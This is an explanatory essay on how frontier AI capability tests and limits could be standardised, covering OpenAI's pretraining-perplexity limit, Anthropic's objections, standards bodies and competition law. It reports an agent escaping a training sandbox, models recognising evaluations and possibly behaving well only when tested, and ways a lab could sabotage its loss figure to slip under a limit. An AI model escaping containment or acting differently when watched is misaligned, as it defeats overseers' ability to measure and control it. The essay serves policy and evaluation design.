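Suppose a government wants to evaluate whether a new model could break into a company's network. A standard for that evaluation would have to settle six things.

| Part | What the standard has to settle |
|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Which simulated networks the model attacks, and whether developers may see them first |
| **Test setup** | What instructions, memory and software tools the model gets |
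| **Effort allowed** | How many attempts, how much time and how much computing |
| **Scoring** | Whether a partial break-in counts, and who or what judges it |
| **Pass mark** | The success rate at which the developer must act |
| **Tester** | The developer, an auditor it pays, or a government |

The test setup alone can change a model's score enough to affect which of two models looks better. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified the result. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 percent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 percent.

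Both of Astra's scores are valid. The score from the standard setup is better for comparing models, and the score from the adapted setup gives a better idea of what a skilled user could get Astra to do. For a dangerous ability, the adapted score usually matters more, because a criminal will also adapt the setup.

Effort and scoring have similar effects. If a model breaks into a network on 10 percent of its attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Two laboratories could therefore truthfully report 10 percent and 65 percent for the same model.

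A pass mark is unreliable if the test has too few tasks. Suppose a developer must act if its model succeeds on more than 20 percent of tasks, and the model's true success rate is 25 percent. The model would still score within the limit by chance about a quarter of the time on a 50-task test, but less than 1 percent of the time on a 500-task test.

The choice of tester matters because a developer usually wants its model to score low on a test of dangerous abilities, and a test run with little effort will produce a low score. If a developer gives its model poor tools and only one attempt at a hacking test, the result will look reassuring, and customers are unlikely to find out that the test was weak. Wi-Fi makers had the opposite incentive, because a badly prepared product failed and could not use the logo.

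### What the efforts so far have produced

Government AI institutes in several countries have run joint tests. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise compared safeguards in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested how agents handled fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking tasks. Its participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not rating the models. The institutes have therefore learned a good deal about test setups and scoring but have not set a pass mark.

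MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released a benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the chatbot on its responses. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons keeps another set hidden so that nobody can train a model on the answers. To earn the top grade, a chatbot must break the rules in fewer than 0.1 percent of its responses. The middle grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a set of reference models, so a "good" chatbot is roughly as safe as its competitors were when MLCommons chose the references. The benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, not whether a model could run a hacking campaign.

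Formal standards bodies have written mostly about management. An ISO standard published in 2023 sets out how companies should organise their oversight of AI, and a company can be certified against it without anyone testing a particular model. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they decided to let some drafts skip the final vote. The delay contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems. The requested standards are for those systems, not for the most capable general-purpose models.

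For the latter, the act requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools", although few exist. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Developers that sign it promise to try to draw out a model's full abilities and to give testers enough time, which the code puts at 20 working days for most purposes. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code still leaves developers to choose most of the tasks and decide how much risk they will accept.

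In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to pick auditors before they know what those standards require. Lerner and Tirole's model suggests that companies will prefer lenient auditors, and an AI company's customers can't easily tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. How strict the audits are will therefore depend largely on whether the January standards specify what an auditor must examine.

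### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

None of these efforts gives a single number that every laboratory could report. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one such number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, earning rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts tokens, the skill it learns in the first stage. If a pretrained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, and if it gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm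 of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 0.69 for a perplexity of 2 and 1.39 for a perplexity of 4. On both measures, lower numbers mean better predictions.

OpenAI published its scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores for METR, which evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample was small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and describes this as doubtful but possible.

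*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's post. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Companies would agree not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. At the recent pace, OpenAI's models would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the older pace.

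On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. OpenAI backed perplexity as the common measure. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

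### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called the article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

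Its most important limitation is that it misses reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
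| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

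Kaplan's next objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give a model goals its developer did not intend. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones helped to cause some recent incidents. Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its loss figure worse without weakening the model.

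*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much a limit on pretraining would slow AI progress if reinforcement learning continued. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and found that, among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If this applied to the leading laboratories, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies under a limit would probably work harder on reinforcement learning than these developers did. Even so, slowing progress by a quarter or a third would allow some extra time for safety work.

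Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures. These measures are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are harder to define than loss. The capability index, which measures overall ability, is built from benchmarks, so it shares their faults, including the sensitivity to differences in setup that gave Astra two very different scores.

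### Who gains from each measure

A measure can favour a company through details that look purely technical. For example, two models might each give the word "tomatoes" a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39 per token. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 per token. The second model appears much better, even though both predict the word equally well.

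Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit, and Anthropic would have to stop first. Measuring loss per character would remove this bias. The companies would still have to agree on which text to use for the test, because a model trained on a lot of code will do better on a sample of code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could prepare a shared set of text fairly easily.

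It is less clear which company would lose more from a limit on pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase calculates that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, but its pretraining has improved quickly since then. OpenAI proposed the limit even though it would restrict the company's newest source of progress. Anthropic objected, although it could still have used its thousands of reinforcement learning environments under the limit. Neither position looks like simple self-interest, although each company preferred a measure that it already calculates.

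The argument over which measure to use is fairly close to the first game, with designs X and Y. Both companies would gain from a common measure, but each has some reason to prefer its own. Publishing a loss curve also has a drawback, because it shows competitors how far ahead or behind a company is. Still, Anthropic published its curve twelve days after OpenAI did, so at least one rival was willing to follow. Don't Worry About the Vase called on Google and the other laboratories to do the same.

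A standard can also combine the two measures, which is much easier here than it was in radio. IEEE put two transmission methods into the first Wi-Fi standard, which allowed products that could not communicate with each other. An AI standard could require laboratories to stay within limits on both loss and a capability index. GPT-4.5 might then have reached the limit on loss and o3 the limit on capability. Using both measures would make the standard stricter and more expensive to check, but it would not make any equipment incompatible.

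Obeying the limit is a different problem, which resembles the testing game without a penalty. A laboratory that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and may lose the help of a stronger model in its own research. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. That is true only if the others follow the rules, and a laboratory can't see its rivals' unreleased models. Agreeing on how to measure the limit would make breaches easier to define but wouldn't give anyone a reason to avoid them.

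### How a laboratory could cheat

A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to make their models look worse, whereas most benchmark cheating is meant to make them look better. Larsen and colleagues describe a simple way to do this, which is to train a model never to use the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

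An auditor would spot that at once, but a subtler version might be harder to see. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to be badly wrong about one token in a thousand, with a loss of 50 on each. Its average loss would rise to about 0.75, which would hide nearly four months of progress at the recent pace.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to see whether it had hidden abilities. But it may be hard to say what counts as cheating, because a company might have good engineering reasons to change how it splits words into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could also worsen the model's score.

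Even a laboratory that obeyed the limit could keep looking for better training methods and save them for later. If research continued at the recent pace during a one-year limit, the laboratory would find methods that improve loss by as much as OpenAI did in seven years at the older pace. It could use them soon after the limit was lifted, or a thief could use them earlier. The research would probably go more slowly than this, because the benefits of some methods only show up in large training runs. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on training methods as well, but compliance with that limit would be even harder to check.

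They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party decides disputed cases. Even a flawed limit would delay some progress, and companies could improve it once it existed. The Wi-Fi Alliance raised its security requirements in a similar way, but its members already needed the logo, whereas a company that disliked a tighter limit on perplexity could leave the agreement.

### Tests that wear out

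A Wi-Fi test can stay useful for years because routers do not learn from it. AI evaluations often become useless much faster. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, Astra had a perfect score, though only on an adapted setup.

A low score on a hard test can be good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more it can do. Once every new model gets full marks on a hacking test, the test can no longer distinguish a model that can break into a small office from one that can break into a power company. The standard then needs harder tasks, and perhaps a new pass mark, because results on the old and new tasks aren't directly comparable.

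Lorica notes that pretraining loss has remained useful as many benchmarks became obsolete, which is a large part of its appeal. A model can keep getting better at predicting text until only the unpredictable part remains. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, and Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of the proposal.

### Models that suspect a test

A radio works the same way in a laboratory as in a house, but an AI model may behave differently if it has worked out that someone is testing it. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

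Suppose a model does something harmful in 10 percent of tempting situations but behaves perfectly whenever it detects signs of a test. If it detects them in 96 percent of trials, the tester will see harm in only 0.4 percent of trials. Running more trials would measure the 0.4 percent more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 10 percent.

The UK result does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can mention that it may be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. It may also suspect tests during ordinary use, and so could behave similarly in both settings. But an evaluator who sees good behaviour can no longer be sure what caused it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as perplexity falls, so the problem is likely to grow.

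Car emissions tests are a closer comparison than radio. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. The EU later added tests on public roads. AI developers can similarly study a model's behaviour in real use, or build tests from real tasks so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But while Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and investigators could find it, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how much its behaviour changes when it detects signs of a test.

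A standard can at least require testers to report how often the model seemed to identify a possible test. This would add a seventh item to the table, one that phone and Wi-Fi laboratories never needed.

### Who should write the standards

Tests become obsolete so quickly that a slow committee may be the wrong body to write them. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) makes this argument from 50 interviews with standards experts, which focused on bias in language models. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to write a standard. If it had begun one based on ARC-AGI-3 when the test appeared, the standard would come out between September 2027 and March 2029, at least ten months after a model achieved a perfect score.

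Roberts and Ziosi, of Oxford, propose that formal bodies standardise settled matters, such as how a company should manage risk and document its tests. Faster organisations, including MLCommons and the government AI institutes, would write the detailed methods for testing new models. A formal standard that required companies to test their models for bias could refer to one of these methods, and the organisation that wrote the method would update it.

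They considered replacing the formal bodies altogether, as the IETF largely did for the internet. They rejected this because internet standards let products work together, so companies had their own reasons to write good ones. Companies have weaker reasons to write good safety standards, which is the same difference that separates the first game from the second. The formal bodies' connections to regulators and certification schemes can supply some pressure.

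The interviews also suggest that formal committees struggle with questions of value. One interviewee said that a fairness standard based on an American rule of thumb would be illegal to apply in Britain. Under that rule, a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Engineers can't resolve a disagreement between two countries' equality laws with better measurements.

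The obvious objection to Roberts and Ziosi is that companies may settle a matter in their own favour before the formal bodies act. If those bodies wait, developers will build their software, staff and published records around their own tests, creating an installed base that makes it hard for a later committee to choose anything else. This happened to a mild degree with Wi-Fi, where certifying products to a draft made the final standard harder to change, but customers could at least tell whether the products connected. If AI companies settle on evaluations that are too easy, a late standard could make them official.

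Acting early through a formal body would not necessarily prevent this. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's fast procedures involve less scrutiny and could let companies take control. ISO's normal procedures already favour those who can afford to attend. One interviewee said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society volunteers struggle to find five. Several interviewees also said some leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal committees, so a standard written there might miss what those developers know.

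It therefore matters a lot which faster organisations do the work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues for government institutes, which have technical staff but do not sell models. A small group of like-minded countries could act quickly on matters such as safety thresholds, though other countries would have less reason to accept the result. A worldwide group would be slower but more widely trusted. If the institutes wrote the detailed tests, developers would find it harder to turn their own methods into the standard. But the institutes have so far avoided setting pass marks in their joint tests, and Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes had weak links with the formal standards bodies.

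### Competition law

An agreement among laboratories to limit their models could also be illegal. American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors, and the EU treaty mentions agreements that limit technical development. Fear of these laws has stopped companies from coordinating before. For example, American radio stations avoided choosing an AM stereo system together.

In a case about diesel cars, the European Commission accepted carmakers' work on a compatibility standard but punished their agreement to hold back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission did not object to the companies' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An agreed limit on AI would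 have a much better purpose than the carmakers' agreement, which left the air dirtier, but it would also be an agreement among competitors not to make their products as good as they could.

Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States as well. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

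The legal risk is smaller for shared test methods, especially if any company can take part and nobody has to use the result. Publishing loss curves is also safer than exchanging them privately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one in which laboratories would "individually" use the measure and each adopt the limits. This arrangement is the safest legally, because a company may restrain itself without breaking competition law, but it is also the easiest to abandon. A court could still infer an agreement if rivals had clearly coordinated their promises.

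Government approval protects companies from competition law only if it has a legal basis. Altman has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further the aims of the White House accord, under which the companies promised to develop safety standards. But the accord is voluntary, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. Congress could require a limit or exempt an agreement from competition law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for AI legislation, including compulsory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit. Such a law could protect companies that slowed down together and penalise any that didn't.
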